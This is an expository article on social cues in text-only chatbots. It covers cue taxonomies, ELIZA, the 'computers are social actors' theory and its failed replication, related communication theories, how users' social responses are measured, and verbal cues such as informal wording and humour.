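# Social cues in text-only chatbots

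## What a social cue is, and which ones a text chatbot can show

A chatbot is a computer program that people converse with in ordinary language, usually by typing. People often treat chatbots a little like other people. They thank the program, find it friendly or curt, or feel that somebody is there. Researchers call the features that can trigger these reactions social cues. A text chatbot has no voice or moving body, so its cues are small things such as a greeting, a profile picture, an emoji or a pause before the reply. Designers can add or remove most of them.

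Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot when a parcel will come. The chatbot could reply, "Your parcel will arrive on Thursday." Or it could wait two seconds and then send, "Hello, I'm Mia. Your parcel will arrive on Thursday 🙂". The second version adds a pause, a greeting, a name, the word "I" and an emoji, but no more information about the parcel.

A cue bundle is a set of social cues that an experimenter deliberately changes together, so their separate effects can't be told apart. *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients’ Perceived Anthropomorphism, Social Presence*, a web-based experiment, compared two versions of a health care chatbot. One was named Xiaoling and introduced itself, greeted patients, thanked them and said goodbye. The other was called "service assistant" and used words like "start" and "quit". The experimenters told all participants beforehand that the service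 was run by a chatbot, not a human. If patients had preferred the Xiaoling version, the experimenters could not have determined whether the name or the goodbye was responsible.

### The cue, the reading and the response

A social cue is a design feature of an agent that can, but need not, prompt the reactions people have to other people. *Designing the Human-Chatbot Interaction* (Morana, 2019) defines it more strictly, based on the idea that people mindlessly apply social rules to computers. Under that definition, a cue automatically triggers a reaction that would be appropriate toward a human but is inappropriate toward a chatbot. A greeting that prompted no such reaction would therefore not be a cue, and no experiment could find a cue that had no effect. This is hard to reconcile with Morana's own laboratory results, in which response time changed the sense of social contact among novices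 but made no significant difference among experienced users. Calling the reaction inappropriate also assumes too much, because someone who thanks a chatbot may be confused about what it is or may just be polite.

An older definition comes from research on human behaviour and robots. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (2023), a review of how robots might read the people around them (HRI is human-robot interaction), adopts Fiore and colleagues' definition of cues as biological and physical features that an observer notices because they may carry useful information. This definition fits a raised eyebrow better than it fits a chat window, because a chatbot has no body and its features come from choices that people made about the software.

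Barbieri (2022), in a thesis on people's relationships with media, distinguishes a cue from a social signal, which is the user's interpretation of one or more cues. That interpretation depends on the situation and on the user's own motives. It is followed by a social response, which is a feeling, a judgement or an action. For example, the smiley in Mia's message is a cue. A user might interpret it as "she's being nice" or as "they want a good review". The same smiley can lead to several responses, such as liking the chatbot, trusting it, typing "thanks!" or closing the window.

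Pantic et al. note that researchers share no common definition of a social signal. They define it from the sender's side, as something an agent produces and shows through behaviour. Barbieri considers it virtually impossible, with present knowledge, to match every cue or combination of cues with a meaning. If that is right, designers can use a list of cues to see what they can change in a chatbot, but not to predict how users will interpret the change.

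### Text-only agents and the impressions they leave

A text-only agent is a conversational system that communicates in a chat window, without voice or an animated body, though it may have a still profile picture. Motger, Franch and Marco (2021), in *Conversational Agents in Software Engineering*, surveyed earlier reviews and found that most authors use "chatbot" and "conversational agent" interchangeably. Their own definition covers software that simulates human conversation, through text or voice, to help a user reach a specific goal. That goal fits a booking assistant better than a companion, but *The effects of response time on older and young adults’ interaction experience* counts virtual companions, which offer company and emotional support, as one of the main types of chatbot.

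How the agent produces its words also affects what "design feature" means. In Morana's 2019 description, a chatbot identifies what the user wants, selects the matching dialogue and sends the reply. Somebody wrote every greeting such a chatbot uses. A large language model (a system trained on very large amounts of text) composes a new reply each time, and its developer steers the manner only in general, through training and instructions. When such a system opens with "Sorry to hear that", perhaps nobody chose those words for that moment. They still count as a cue, since the developer could have steered the system away from them and the user sees the same words whether or not somebody chose them.

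Lifelikeness, the impression that the agent is alive or human, is easily confused with responsiveness, the impression that it attends to what this user has said. If the customer had mentioned that a sister's birthday was on Friday, the chatbot might have replied, "Thursday, so a day before the birthday." This reply has no name, no emoji and no "I", but unlike Mia's hello, which could go to anyone, it only makes sense as an answer to this customer.

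Psychologists often use "responsiveness" to mean more than attention. Van Pinxteren, Pluymaekers and Lemmink (2020), in *Human-like communication in conversational agents*, adopt a definition of perceived responsiveness as "a sense of felt understanding, validation and caring". Caring overlaps with warmth, but a chatbot can sound warm while ignoring everything the user wrote, so the narrower sense is useful for distinguishing the two. There is some evidence that users distinguish them too. *Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages*, an online study with 168 participants, added simple cues to short messages. Socially oriented cues affected perceived warmth, anthropomorphism and most of the five standard personality traits, while responsive cues affected only neuroticism. However, participants judged prepared vignettes rather than holding a conversation,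 which is arguably a poor setting for studying responsiveness because they had said nothing for the chatbot to respond to.

Anthropomorphism is attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. Van Pinxteren and colleagues give personality, feelings and rational thought as typical examples. Users can do this without being mistaken about what the thing is. For example, people attribute malice to printers while knowing that they are machines.

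Social presence is the sense of being in contact with another person or social being. *Understanding the Design Elements Affecting User Acceptance of Intelligent Agents* (Elshan, Zierau and colleagues, 2022) uses an older definition, the extent to which other beings "appear to exist and react to the user". Because this definition covers both existing and reacting, a high score for social presence could come from lifelikeness, responsiveness or both. The paper distinguishes social presence from perceived humanness, which concerns whether a user can tell the agent from a human.

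It can also be ambiguous who is present. *Explicating Cues* (Xu and Liao, 2020) distinguishes the sense of meeting somebody through a medium from the sense that the medium itself is a social actor. A customer has the first experience if they believe that an employee called Mia is typing, and the second if they know that Mia is software but still feel some company. A social impression need not replace the mechanical one. A meta-analysis of customers' responses to automated agents (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) describes these agents as hybrids that make people feel they are dealing with both something humanlike and a machine.

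### The taxonomy of 2019

By the late 2010s, studies of social cues were scattered across several fields, each with its own terms. In *A Taxonomy of Social Cues for Conversational Agents*, Feine, Gnewuch and colleagues (2019) set out to organize the cues in a single scheme. They identified an initial set through a systematic literature review, then grouped the cues using theories of communication between people. According to Barbieri, they drew chiefly on a 1976 scheme by Leathers that distinguishes visual, auditory and invisible channels. They checked their grouping through card sorting, in which people place items under the categories where they think each belongs. Finally, they classified a broader set of cues from research and practice.

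Card sorting is a sensible way to check whether categories are natural and simple to use, but it cannot show that a cue affects users. For example, a yawn may clearly belong under vocal sounds even if it has no effect on users.

The resulting scheme has four categories and ten subcategories. The examples below follow Barbieri's account of it, and the last column shows how it applies to a chat window.

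| Category | Subcategory | Examples | In a text-only agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | Content: what the words mean | Greetings, small talk, jokes, praise, apologies | Yes |
| Verbal | Style: how the agent words it | Formality, sentence complexity, abbreviations | Yes |
| Visual | Agent appearance | Name tag, gender, age, clothing, photorealism | Yes, in a still picture or label |
| Visual | Computer-mediated communication: marks that add to or alter a text | Emoticons, typeface | Yes |
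| Visual | Kinesics: body movement | Gestures, eye movement, posture shifts | No |
| Visual | Proxemics: space and distance | Background, conversational distance | Background at most |
| Auditory | Voice qualities | Pitch range, volume, tempo | No |
| Auditory | Vocalisations: sounds that are not words | Laughing, whispering, yawning | No |
| Invisible | Chronemics: timing | Response time | Yes |
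| Invisible | Haptics: touch | Touch, temperature | No |

A text-only agent has no voice or body, but it can still show cues from five subcategories and a small part of a sixth. It can also express some of the missing cues in another form. It cannot laugh, but it can write "haha", which is a verbal cue, and it can use a smiley in place of a facial smile. A name can count twice, because "I'm Mia" is verbal content and the label "Mia" above the message is part of the agent's appearance.

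Maenhout, Peuters and colleagues (2021) used this reduced scheme to plan a text-based health chatbot for Flemish 12- to 15-year-olds. As they report in *Participatory Development and Pilot Testing of an Adolescent Health Promotion Chatbot*, they left out the auditory category and searched the literature for verbal, visual and timing cues.

Feine and colleagues also tried the taxonomy on three existing agents. By Barbieri's account, they found 11 cues in Poncho, a text chatbot on Facebook Messenger with a static profile image, 16 in Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, and 24 in SARA, an animated conference assistant with a voice. So a text chatbot lacks many cues but still has more than one might expect. The counts alone cannot show how social the three agents seem, because a farewell and a moving face each count as one cue. Nor can they establish that more cues mean a stronger communicative potential,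 a view Barbieri attributes to Feine and colleagues. Lombard and Xu, in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, instead divide cues into primary and secondary ones, with different roles in making a medium seem like a social actor.

The boundaries between the categories are also somewhat unclear. Barbieri's table puts "first turn", meaning who opens the conversation, under verbal content. Morana, who co-wrote the taxonomy, puts it under timing in his slides of the same year. Both placements make sense, because opening a conversation involves choosing what to say and when to say it.

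A study of social cues can also leave out timing altogether. Nißen, Rüegger and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Health Care Chatbot Personas With Different Social Roles*, designed text-based health chatbots using six cues from this taxonomy and seven from an earlier framework. These 13 cues include the avatar, display name, emojis, forms of address, humour and self-disclosure, but not response time. Timing also gets less attention than appearance in the wider literature. Elshan and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on text, voice and embodied agents and counted 46 investigations of the agent's appearance and 11 of timing.

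### Sorting cues by what they are for

The taxonomy sorts cues by the channel that carries them. Van Pinxteren and colleagues also consider how the behaviour is supposed to build a relationship. They reviewed 61 articles on chatbots, avatars and robots and arranged the behaviours in a grid of nine cells. One side of the grid is modality, which can be verbal, nonverbal or appearance. The other is footing, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the way two parties align their understanding of an encounter. An agent can seek common footing by resembling humans in general, by resembling this particular user, or by being responsive. All but four of the studies fitted into at least one cell.

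The 2019 taxonomy mostly misses whether a text-only agent's words respond to what the user said. It classifies "Sorry to hear that" as an apology or an expression of sympathy, and therefore as verbal content, whether the phrase follows news of a lost parcel or a request for opening hours. Whether the phrase is responsive depends on the message before it, and a relation between two messages is hard to record in a list of features that the agent displays. Elshan and colleagues found the same gap when they used the taxonomy to code their papers, and they added a verbal subcategory, adaptivity, for cases in which the agent adapts its words to the user.

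The grid also has a weakness, because someone has to decide what each behaviour is for. Van Pinxteren and colleagues file humour under responsiveness because it conveys empathy, but many jokes are unrelated to what the other person just said. They file an agent's recall across several encounters under similarity to humans because remembering is a human ability, but a user whose chatbot remembers her bad knee would more likely feel that it had listened. By the definitions above, humour is often a cue to lifelikeness and recall is mainly a cue to responsiveness, so the two would swap categories.

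Xu and Liao instead classify what researchers in different traditions have meant by "cue". They distinguish four meanings: social signals such as voice and gaze, marks of a social category such as a group name or colour, elements of a message, and affordances, which are features of the technology such as navigation buttons. Wording, emojis, pauses and "is typing" notices all count as message elements, so the typology is too coarse for comparing one text chatbot with another. The Feine scheme is better for that. Xu and Liao's category of group marks is still useful because it includes cues that point to an organisation rather than a person.

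### Hard cases

Several ordinary features of chat windows are hard to classify under this definition. A rough test is whether replacing the feature with a plainer one that does the same job could change how users feel about the agent as a social partner.

A company logo shown in place of a face belongs under agent appearance. It gives no hint of anything alive, but it identifies whom the agent speaks for, which makes it a group mark in Xu and Liao's sense. People also respond differently to an official than to a friend. Nißen and colleagues used that difference to design four chatbot personas at increasing closeness to the user: an institution, an expert, a peer and the user's own inner voice. A logo is therefore probably a weak social cue that signals a role and some distance, so a blank circle would be a cleaner control for an experiment's "no cue" condition.

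Chatbots that run on large language models commonly display a reply bit by bit as the model generates it. This changes the timing of the words but not the words themselves, and the user can see it happen, so the label "invisible" doesn't fit well. It is hard to say what human behaviour the display resembles, though it is closer to speech than to most messaging apps, where another person's text arrives whole. It also has a practical use, because users can start reading sooner. Text that appears word by word can prompt a social reaction, which is enough to make it a candidate social cue. Testing whether it does would require comparing it with a block of text that appears when the word-by-word version would finish, and perhaps also with one that appears when that version would start, because the display affects both times.

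Some chatbots show the label "Thinking" while they work, though "Processing" would do the same job. If users feel differently about the two labels, the difference comes from a verb that people normally use for minds. Van Pinxteren and colleagues suggested phrases such as "let me think" as a topic for future research, on the grounds that they signal human cognitive processes. A status label is less personal than a sentence with "me" in it, but it also uses the language of human thought, which makes it a verbal cue to lifelikeness. It does little to make the chatbot seem responsive, because the same label appears whatever the user has asked.

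A plain loading wheel is best treated as system feedback rather than a social cue, although it fits a common definition of a typing indicator. Morana defines a typing indicator as visual feedback that a response is being prepared, which a wheel also provides. But people know the three moving dots from conversations with friends, while they know the wheel from slow software. Checking whether users noticed the indicator cannot settle whether it is a social cue. In Morana's preliminary data, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the chatbot had indicated that it was preparing a message. The ratings were 6.78 with three dots, 6.89 with a "typing" indicator and 2.59 with neither. A wheel might well score as high, because people can understand that a reply is on its way without any sense of a social partner.

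A deliberate delay is hard to classify because it depends on the designer's intention. Morana defines response time as the time the agent takes to respond, whatever the cause. A user cannot see whether the server was slow or a designer added two seconds, so either delay can prompt the same reaction. Only the added delay is fully a design feature, since a slow server is at most something the designer left alone. Barbieri reports that Hegel and colleagues made a similar distinction for robots in 2011, between the designer's explicit and implicit intentions. Unlike an emoji, timing cannot be left out, because even the bare reply about the parcel arrives after some interval, and a user may infer from an instant answer that no human typed it. Morana's experiment on response time therefore had no untimed baseline. Its four conditions were a near-instant reply, a dynamic delay, and fixed delays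 of medium and long duration.

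## Why people respond socially to text, and how the response is measured

### ELIZA

People responded socially to text on a machine long before anyone studied emojis or typing indicators. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, which many people consider the first chatbot. Users typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a distant computer, and the same typewriter printed the reply in capital letters, with no picture.

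In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program so fully that he expected its magic to wear off. ELIZA searches the user's sentence for a keyword, which comes with templates for taking sentences apart and rules for reassembling the pieces. Given "It seems that you hate me", one template finds "you" with "me" somewhere after it and picks out the words between them, here "hate". The matching rule drops "It seems that", swaps the pronouns and adds a stock opening, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The program would treat "admire" or "owe money to" the same way. When it finds no keyword, it prints a remark that would fit anywhere or goes back to something the user typed earlier.

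ELIZA's best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns patients' words into questions. Weizenbaum picked this role because patients accept a therapist who seems to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum argued that the speaker supplies this assumption, whether or not it is true, and that it protects the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood". So ELIZA mainly created an impression of responsiveness. It used "I" and could print that it was sorry to hear that someone was depressed, but little else made it seem alive.

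According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), Weizenbaum reported that users who played along felt very much as though they were talking with a sympathetic human. The paper calls this the ELIZA effect, Douglas Hofstadter's term for people attributing much more complicated processes and abilities to a conversational system than it deserves. The definition fits ELIZA easily, because nobody thinks a template understands hatred. It is harder to apply to a large language model, because people disagree about how much understanding to credit it with.

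ELIZA provides only limited evidence that people respond socially to text. Weizenbaum's paper offers a sample conversation, with no comparison group and no measurements. He also noted that ELIZA performed best when users were told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist, so some of the social behaviour may have come from the instructions. These limits may not have bothered him. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, including how people interpret and misinterpret what they read, and never meant to invent the chatbot.

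### The argument that computers are social actors

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and their colleagues ran dozens of experiments on people's social reactions to computers and other media. Their explanation goes by the name "computers are social actors", or CASA, and it needs no therapist and no playing along. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People acquired their social rules by dealing with other people.
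2. A machine needs only a few humanlike cues to set off those rules.
3. The rules run automatically, even in people who know that the machine is not a person.
4. **Thus:** people will treat computers in many of the ways they treat each other.

In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) use evolution to explain why people respond socially to media. They argue that for nearly all of human history, anything that acted socially was a person, so the brain had no need to evolve a way to detect imitations. Later versions of the argument rely more on social scripts, which are people's learned models of how a familiar kind of encounter goes, such as ordering a beer. If the response is an evolved reflex, it should look much the same in 2026 as in 1996, but if it depends on scripts, it could change within a few years as people learn new ones.

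The claim about minimal cues rests on the idea that mistaking a person for a machine is worse than mistaking a machine for a person. Reeves and Nass think that people follow the rule "When in doubt, treat it as human", and that a computer that uses language and takes turns is humanlike enough to create doubt. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) point out in *Building a Stronger CASA* that Nass and Moon required "enough cues" without defining how many. They doubt that googly eyes on a stapler would be enough, partly because the object must also seem to be the source of a message and not just a channel for somebody else's. Without a threshold, a defender of CASA can explain away any failed experiment by saying that the machine showed too few cues.

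Researchers call the automatic part of the social response "mindless", a term from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), who were interested in complex social behaviour that looks thoughtful but may be rather automatic because people aren't attending to the substance of the situation. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) applied the idea to computers, arguing that users follow a script for dealing with humans and ignore the signs that the machine is not social. Reeves and Nass accept that people can override this response by thinking about it, much as a frightened viewer can repeat "it's only a movie", but they argue that this takes effort and doesn't last.

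The reliability of the 1978 study seems less clear than its fame suggests. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a statistics blog post, counted 1,514 citations of it, many of them unsceptical, but the post's author was unsure whether anyone had replicated the finding. CASA doesn't depend on that study, though, because it has its own experiments.

### Are people polite to computers?

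In the most famous of these experiments, Reeves and Nass tested whether people show a computer that asks about itself the same courtesy they show a person. If a teacher asks how you liked her class, you will probably give a kinder answer than if a stranger asked.

Twenty-two people, all daily computer users, came to a laboratory. A computer taught each of them 20 facts about Americans, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, then tested them and marked the answers. It also told everyone that it had done a great job. The screen showed only text and buttons. Half the participants then rated the session on the same computer, and the other half answered identical questions on a different computer across the room.

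People who stayed at the same computer gave more positive ratings on 20 of the 22 adjectives, which included "competent" and "friendly". Their answers also varied less, which Reeves and Nass count as a sign of politeness, because polite people all say roughly the same nice thing. Afterwards, every participant denied that they would ever change an answer to be polite to a computer. In a follow-up, people were less positive on a paper questionnaire than on the computer that had taught them. In another version, the computers had voices, and the differences were the same as with text.

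Reeves and Nass give a good reason to doubt that participants were being polite to the programmer. Participants who had used both machines assumed that one person had programmed both, so politeness towards that person should have raised the ratings on both.

The denials are less persuasive, because people would deny being polite whether they had been polite without noticing or hadn't been polite at all. The case for an unconscious response therefore depends on the difference between two groups of about 11 people. The experiment also can't show which cue mattered, because both groups read the same text and the same self-praise, and only the machine asking the questions changed.

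### The failed replication

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants at a Dutch university and followed the original script closely. The computer again praised itself and called itself "this computer" rather than "I". Heyselaar reports that the average rating in the original was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one, while in the replication it was 5.7 on both. The spread of the answers didn't differ significantly either.

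These results differ greatly. The original difference was roughly one and a half standard deviations, which is extremely large for a psychology experiment, and it came from a tiny sample (Heyselaar counts ten people per group, slightly fewer than the book does). Heyselaar chose her sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect about a third as large, but she could still have missed a small one.

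Heyselaar explains her result by suggesting that CASA holds only for new technology. In the early 1990s, even daily users mostly used computers to write documents and email, so a computer that praised itself was a novelty. She may be right, but her experiment can't show whether the effect faded or was never that large.

Heyselaar also suggests that her participants may have been polite on both machines, because people now tend to assume that computers share everything through the cloud. The averages fit this explanation, since both of her groups gave ratings close to those of the supposedly polite group in the original study and well above those of the supposedly honest one. But this evidence is weak, because Dutch students in 2022 may use rating scales differently from Stanford students thirty years earlier. A paper questionnaire would have helped to test the explanation, since few people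 expect their answers on paper to reach a computer. The original study had one, but Heyselaar left it out because answers might differ on paper for other reasons.

The replication is evidence against the claim that minimal cues are always enough to make everyone respond socially. It is less relevant to current chatbots. The original experimenters deliberately gave the tutor no name, picture or emotional language, but chatbots usually have at least some of these. Chatbots can also respond to what the user types, while the tutor gave everyone the same facts in the same order.

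### Expectations learned from machines

Gambino and colleagues keep CASA's claim that people apply scripts automatically, but suggest that not all of these scripts come from interacting with other people. After decades of using machines that talk, people may have developed separate scripts for them, and may apply these just as mindlessly. For example, a customer who types "parcel late" to a chatbot without a greeting may be following such a script rather than thinking about how software differs from a person.

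This would explain why social responses sometimes change as people get used to a machine. It also fits the finding in *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2022) that a delayed reply raised social presence among people new to chatbots and lowered it among people who had used them. *The Impact of Chatbot Familiarity and Frequency of Use on Human-Likeness* (Göbel, Betke and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 357 people, also concluded that past experience shapes how human a chatbot seems, although a survey can't rule out that people who find chatbots humanlike use them more.

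The proposal can explain almost any result. If users treat a chatbot like a person, they are following a human script, and if they don't, they are following a machine script. To make the proposal testable, researchers would have to describe the machine script first and then predict behaviour from it. Gambino and colleagues themselves say that identifying these scripts is the first step.

A different test of CASA compares responses to machines with responses to people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants made more effort to defer to, engage or appease a "human" interviewer than a computer one. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) pooled 468 effect sizes from 146 studies in which people dealt with either a machine or a human whose performance matched the machine's. People behaved less generously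 and showed less moral concern towards the machines, and found them less competent, likeable and socially present. But trust, task performance and experience of the interaction were generally comparable.

So the strong reading of CASA, that people treat machines just like people, looks wrong for some responses and roughly right for others. The meta-analysis covers robots and virtual humans as well as chatbots, and its literature search ended in February 2024, so it contains little on recent language models. Several effects also varied a lot between studies. Even if people responded identically to machines and humans, that wouldn't prove they were using human scripts with machines, because someone may trust a chatbot and an accountant equally for different reasons.

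### Reading the cues that text leaves

CASA explains why a cue might set off a response at all, but it helps less in explaining why one exclamation mark can matter so much in a chat window. A theory about people writing to each other is more useful for that.

In his social information processing theory, Joseph Walther argued that people adapt to the lack of faces and tones of voice in text. They read the cues that remain, such as punctuation, capital letters and the time a reply takes, and put the same kinds of cues into their own messages. Because each message carries few of them, an impression takes longer to form than it would face to face, but given time it can become just as rich. Walther was responding to researchers who thought that text carried too few cues for real relationships.

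Liebman and Gergle (2016), in *It's (Not) Simply a Matter of Time*, tested part of this by secretly editing live chats between 60 pairs of strangers. Each pair discussed a moral dilemma for 5 or 15 minutes, such as whether to tell an engaged friend that their partner may have cheated. For some pairs, software deleted emoticons, changed exclamation marks to full stops and put words typed in capitals into lower case. The sender still saw the original message, so only the receiver lost the cues. No participant reported noticing the changes.

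Partners liked each other more when they chatted longer and when they used more cues, but the cues helped only when the partners could see them. This suggests that the cues themselves increased liking. If people merely typed more smileys when they were already enjoying themselves, hiding the smileys from their partners shouldn't have made a difference. The cues were more deliberate than in an ordinary chat, though, because the experimenters gave one person in each pair a list of tips for being likeable, which included using emoticons.

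The theory predicts that small features of a chatbot's wording and timing will matter a lot, and that their effect will build up over a conversation. If so, a two-minute experiment would miss much of a cue's effect. Heyselaar's novelty explanation predicts nearly the opposite, that the response should fade with use. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likeable and less believable each time. This supports the novelty explanation, at least for a chatbot built before large language models, though the agent may simply have had little new to say by the third week. Repeating the study with an agent that remembers earlier conversations would be a fairer test.

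The theory also may not transfer to chatbots at all. Both partners in Liebman and Gergle's chats were human, and an emoticon from a human is at least some evidence of that person's mood. A user who knows that a company chose the chatbot's smiley might read it as evidence about the company instead.

### When the agent does something unexpected

Judee Burgoon developed expectancy violations theory to explain how people react when, for example, a stranger stands too close. As Gnewuch and colleagues describe it, people have expectations of how the other party will behave. A violation draws their attention to its source, and they try to work out what it means. They react more favourably to a violation they judge good than to equally good behaviour they expected, and more harshly to one they judge bad than to bad behaviour they expected.

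For chatbots, this means that a cue's effect depends on what the user expects. A customer who expects a crude menu should be more impressed when the chatbot mentions the birthday she brought up earlier than a customer who expected that much. The theory also predicts that adding a human face can do harm, because it leads users to expect conversational skill that the software may lack. In a Penn State article, media researcher Shyam Sundar said that people are pleasantly surprised when a chatbot with few human cues turns out to be highly interactive, while humanlike visual cues may set them up for disappointment.

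CASA makes a cruder prediction for the same case, that more human cues should produce more social responses whatever the user expected. An experiment can distinguish the two predictions if it measures users' expectations before the conversation starts. If researchers ask only afterwards, they can always describe a good result as a pleasant surprise and a bad one as a letdown, so no result could count against the expectation-based theory.

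### Asking people about the response

Testing any of these theories requires measuring the response, and researchers who study chatbots usually do this with questionnaires. That is a problem for CASA, because Reeves and Nass say that people are unaware of responding socially and can't confirm it when asked.

Social presence scales are among the most common measures. John Short and colleagues coined the term in 1976 for how salient the other person is in a conversation over the telephone or a similar medium. Researchers later extended it to feelings of warmth and human contact where no human is involved. Users usually rate their agreement with several statements, such as "there was a sense of human contact" in the conversation, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researchers average the ratings. The average has the same ambiguity as the definition, since it can rise because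 the agent seemed more lifelike or because it seemed more responsive.

Researchers also try to account for mindlessness when they measure anthropomorphism. The University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users' Social Response to Emerging Technologies* defines mindful anthropomorphism as a thoughtful, sincere belief that a non-human thing has human characteristics. In the mindless kind, people rely on prior judgements and may simply accept what they are presented with. Researchers can measure the mindful kind by asking people directly whether the agent seemed humanlike or machinelike. For the mindless kind, they often ask how well words such as "friendly" or "sociable" describe the agent, without mentioning humans.

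The second method is clever because it resembles the politeness experiment, in which nobody asked participants whether they had been polite. But a high score isn't necessarily evidence of a social response. People call a café or a letter from the tax office friendly without treating either as a person, and users who call a chatbot friendly may just be describing its wording.

Researchers still dispute whether mindful or mindless anthropomorphism drives social responses, and earlier findings are mixed. Reeves and Nass thought that real anthropomorphism was rare and that social responses didn't depend on it. Lombard and Xu treat the two kinds as complementary. Their view seems more plausible for chatbots, since the same user can type "thanks" without thinking and later seriously wonder whether the chatbot has feelings.

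### Watching what people do

Behavioural measures avoid some of these problems. A researcher can record how often users say thank you, how long their messages are, how much they disclose, or whether they return the next day. Liebman and Gergle counted the emoticons and exclamation marks in each chat. The spread of answers in the politeness experiment is also a behavioural measure of a sort, because participants did not know it would be measured.

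Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone why someone responds socially to a chatbot. A person may type "please" from habit, or because they believe polite requests get better answers. Only the first is the mindless response that CASA describes. Zhou and colleagues note that researchers measure a single response, such as trust, in several ways, including ratings of trustworthiness, stated intentions and actual behaviour. Two studies of trust may therefore disagree because they measured different things.

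Software can count the humanlike cues in a chatbot's text, but researchers still have to ask or observe users to find out how those cues affect them. *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions* describes a pilot study of three chatbots that ran on large language models. An automated score for anthropomorphism in the chatbots' output didn't match participants' own impressions well. A pilot study can't establish how large the mismatch is, but some mismatch would be expected if the response depends on the reader as well as the text.

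### Three kinds of human-likeness

"Humanlike" may be too broad to measure. A chatbot could have a convincing portrait but a cold manner, or seem able to reason despite having a blank icon. In *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026) divide users' perceptions of text-only agents into appearance, capacity and personality. They used answers from 373 participants to find suitable measures for each, and tested how much social cues common in customer service chatbots influence these perceptions.

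Their direct measures ask about human-likeness as such. The indirect ones ask about characteristics that usually go with being human, and factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike, sorted these as follows:

| Kind of human-likeness | What the indirect measures cover |
|---|---|
| Appearance | A global impression; specific humanlike features |
| Capacity | Feeling and desiring; communicating; choosing; thinking |
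| Personality | Competence; warmth; morality |

The split within capacity is especially useful because a user may readily grant that a chatbot can communicate but deny that it wants anything, and a single score for human-likeness would average the two answers and hide the difference. Likewise, a smiley might make an agent seem warmer without convincing anyone that it can feel. Whether an experimenter concluded that the smiley worked would then depend on whether they measured warmth or the capacity to feel.

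Ischen and colleagues recommend using direct and indirect measures together, because judging whether something is human is different from attributing qualities to it while interacting with it. This is a sensible way to handle the problem with "friendly", because if a cue raises warmth but leaves the direct rating unchanged, users probably like the agent's manner and still know it is a chatbot.

None of the nine indirect measures quite captures responsiveness. The capacity to communicate comes closest, but a user can think that an agent converses well and still feel that it ignored her question. Conversely, ELIZA could leave people feeling heard although it had very little capacity to communicate, and a questionnaire about its human qualities might have missed the main thing it did for them. To measure responsiveness, an experimenter would need to ask separately whether the agent paid attention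 to what the user said.

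## Small talk, humour, empathy and informal wording

A text-only agent shows its user mostly words, so designers can do more with verbal cues than with any other kind. They can add social content, such as a greeting, small talk, a joke, a fact about the agent itself or an expression of concern. Or they can keep the content and change the style by using "I", contractions, slang or hedges such as "probably".

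Suppose a customer writes that the mug she ordered arrived broken. The chatbot could give her the same information in three ways:

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Plain | "A replacement ships on Monday. There is no need to return the broken mug." |
| More social content, same formal style | "Good morning. It is a pity that the mug arrived broken. A replacement ships on Monday. There is no need to return the broken mug. Thank you for your patience." |
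| Same content as the plain version, informal style | "I'll ship you a new one Monday, and you don't have to send the busted mug back." |

The second reply is kind but stiff. The third has no greeting, sympathy or thanks, yet it arguably sounds more like a person. Real chatbots usually combine kindness with informal wording, as do many single phrases. For example, "I'm so sorry!" expresses concern, uses the first person and contains a contraction.

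Hedges are especially hard to test because adding one changes what the customer learns as well as the tone. "It should ship Monday" is more casual than "It ships on Monday", but it is also a weaker promise.

Experimenters can easily leave style out. In *Ready for Take-off?*, an online experiment on vaccination advice for travellers, the humanlike chatbot had a name, greeted and thanked users, praised them and told them about itself. Its only difference in style was a more varied vocabulary. It also had a picture, so the experiment tested a cue bundle, but even without the picture, designers couldn't have learned much about informal wording because both chatbots used formal language.

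Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, drew on earlier studies to list verbal cues that make a service chatbot seem more or less professional. They class an apology as professional and excessive apologising as unprofessional. Small talk counts as professional, but nicknames and exaggerated informality don't. They also recommend the formal German "Sie" for banking and medical support and the informal "du" for shops. If they are right, whether informal wording suits a chatbot depends on the amount and the setting.

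People may respond socially to a chatbot that never says "I", even though the word may be the most obvious sign of a speaker. The tutor in the original politeness experiment never used it, and people still seemed to be polite to the tutor. But that result failed to replicate, and the experiment had no version that used "I", so it couldn't show whether the word has any effect. A better test would compare "I'll ship a new one" with "This service will ship a new one", though these also differ in formality. "We" is even harder to interpret, since it can mean the company, or the chatbot and the user together.

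### Humour

A joke usually relies on the listener to fill in something left unsaid. Getting the joke shows that the listener shares some knowledge with the teller, which psychologists call common ground. A joke also signals that the speaker is being playful, which can make an awkward subject easier to discuss. For example, the chatbot built for *Can a Funny Chatbot Make a Difference?* (Sun, Teljeur and colleagues, 2024) asked people who had missed their walking goal whether their feet were "on strike demanding higher wages". The user needs to know what a strike is to get the joke, and the joke gives them a way to admit to laziness without feeling told off.

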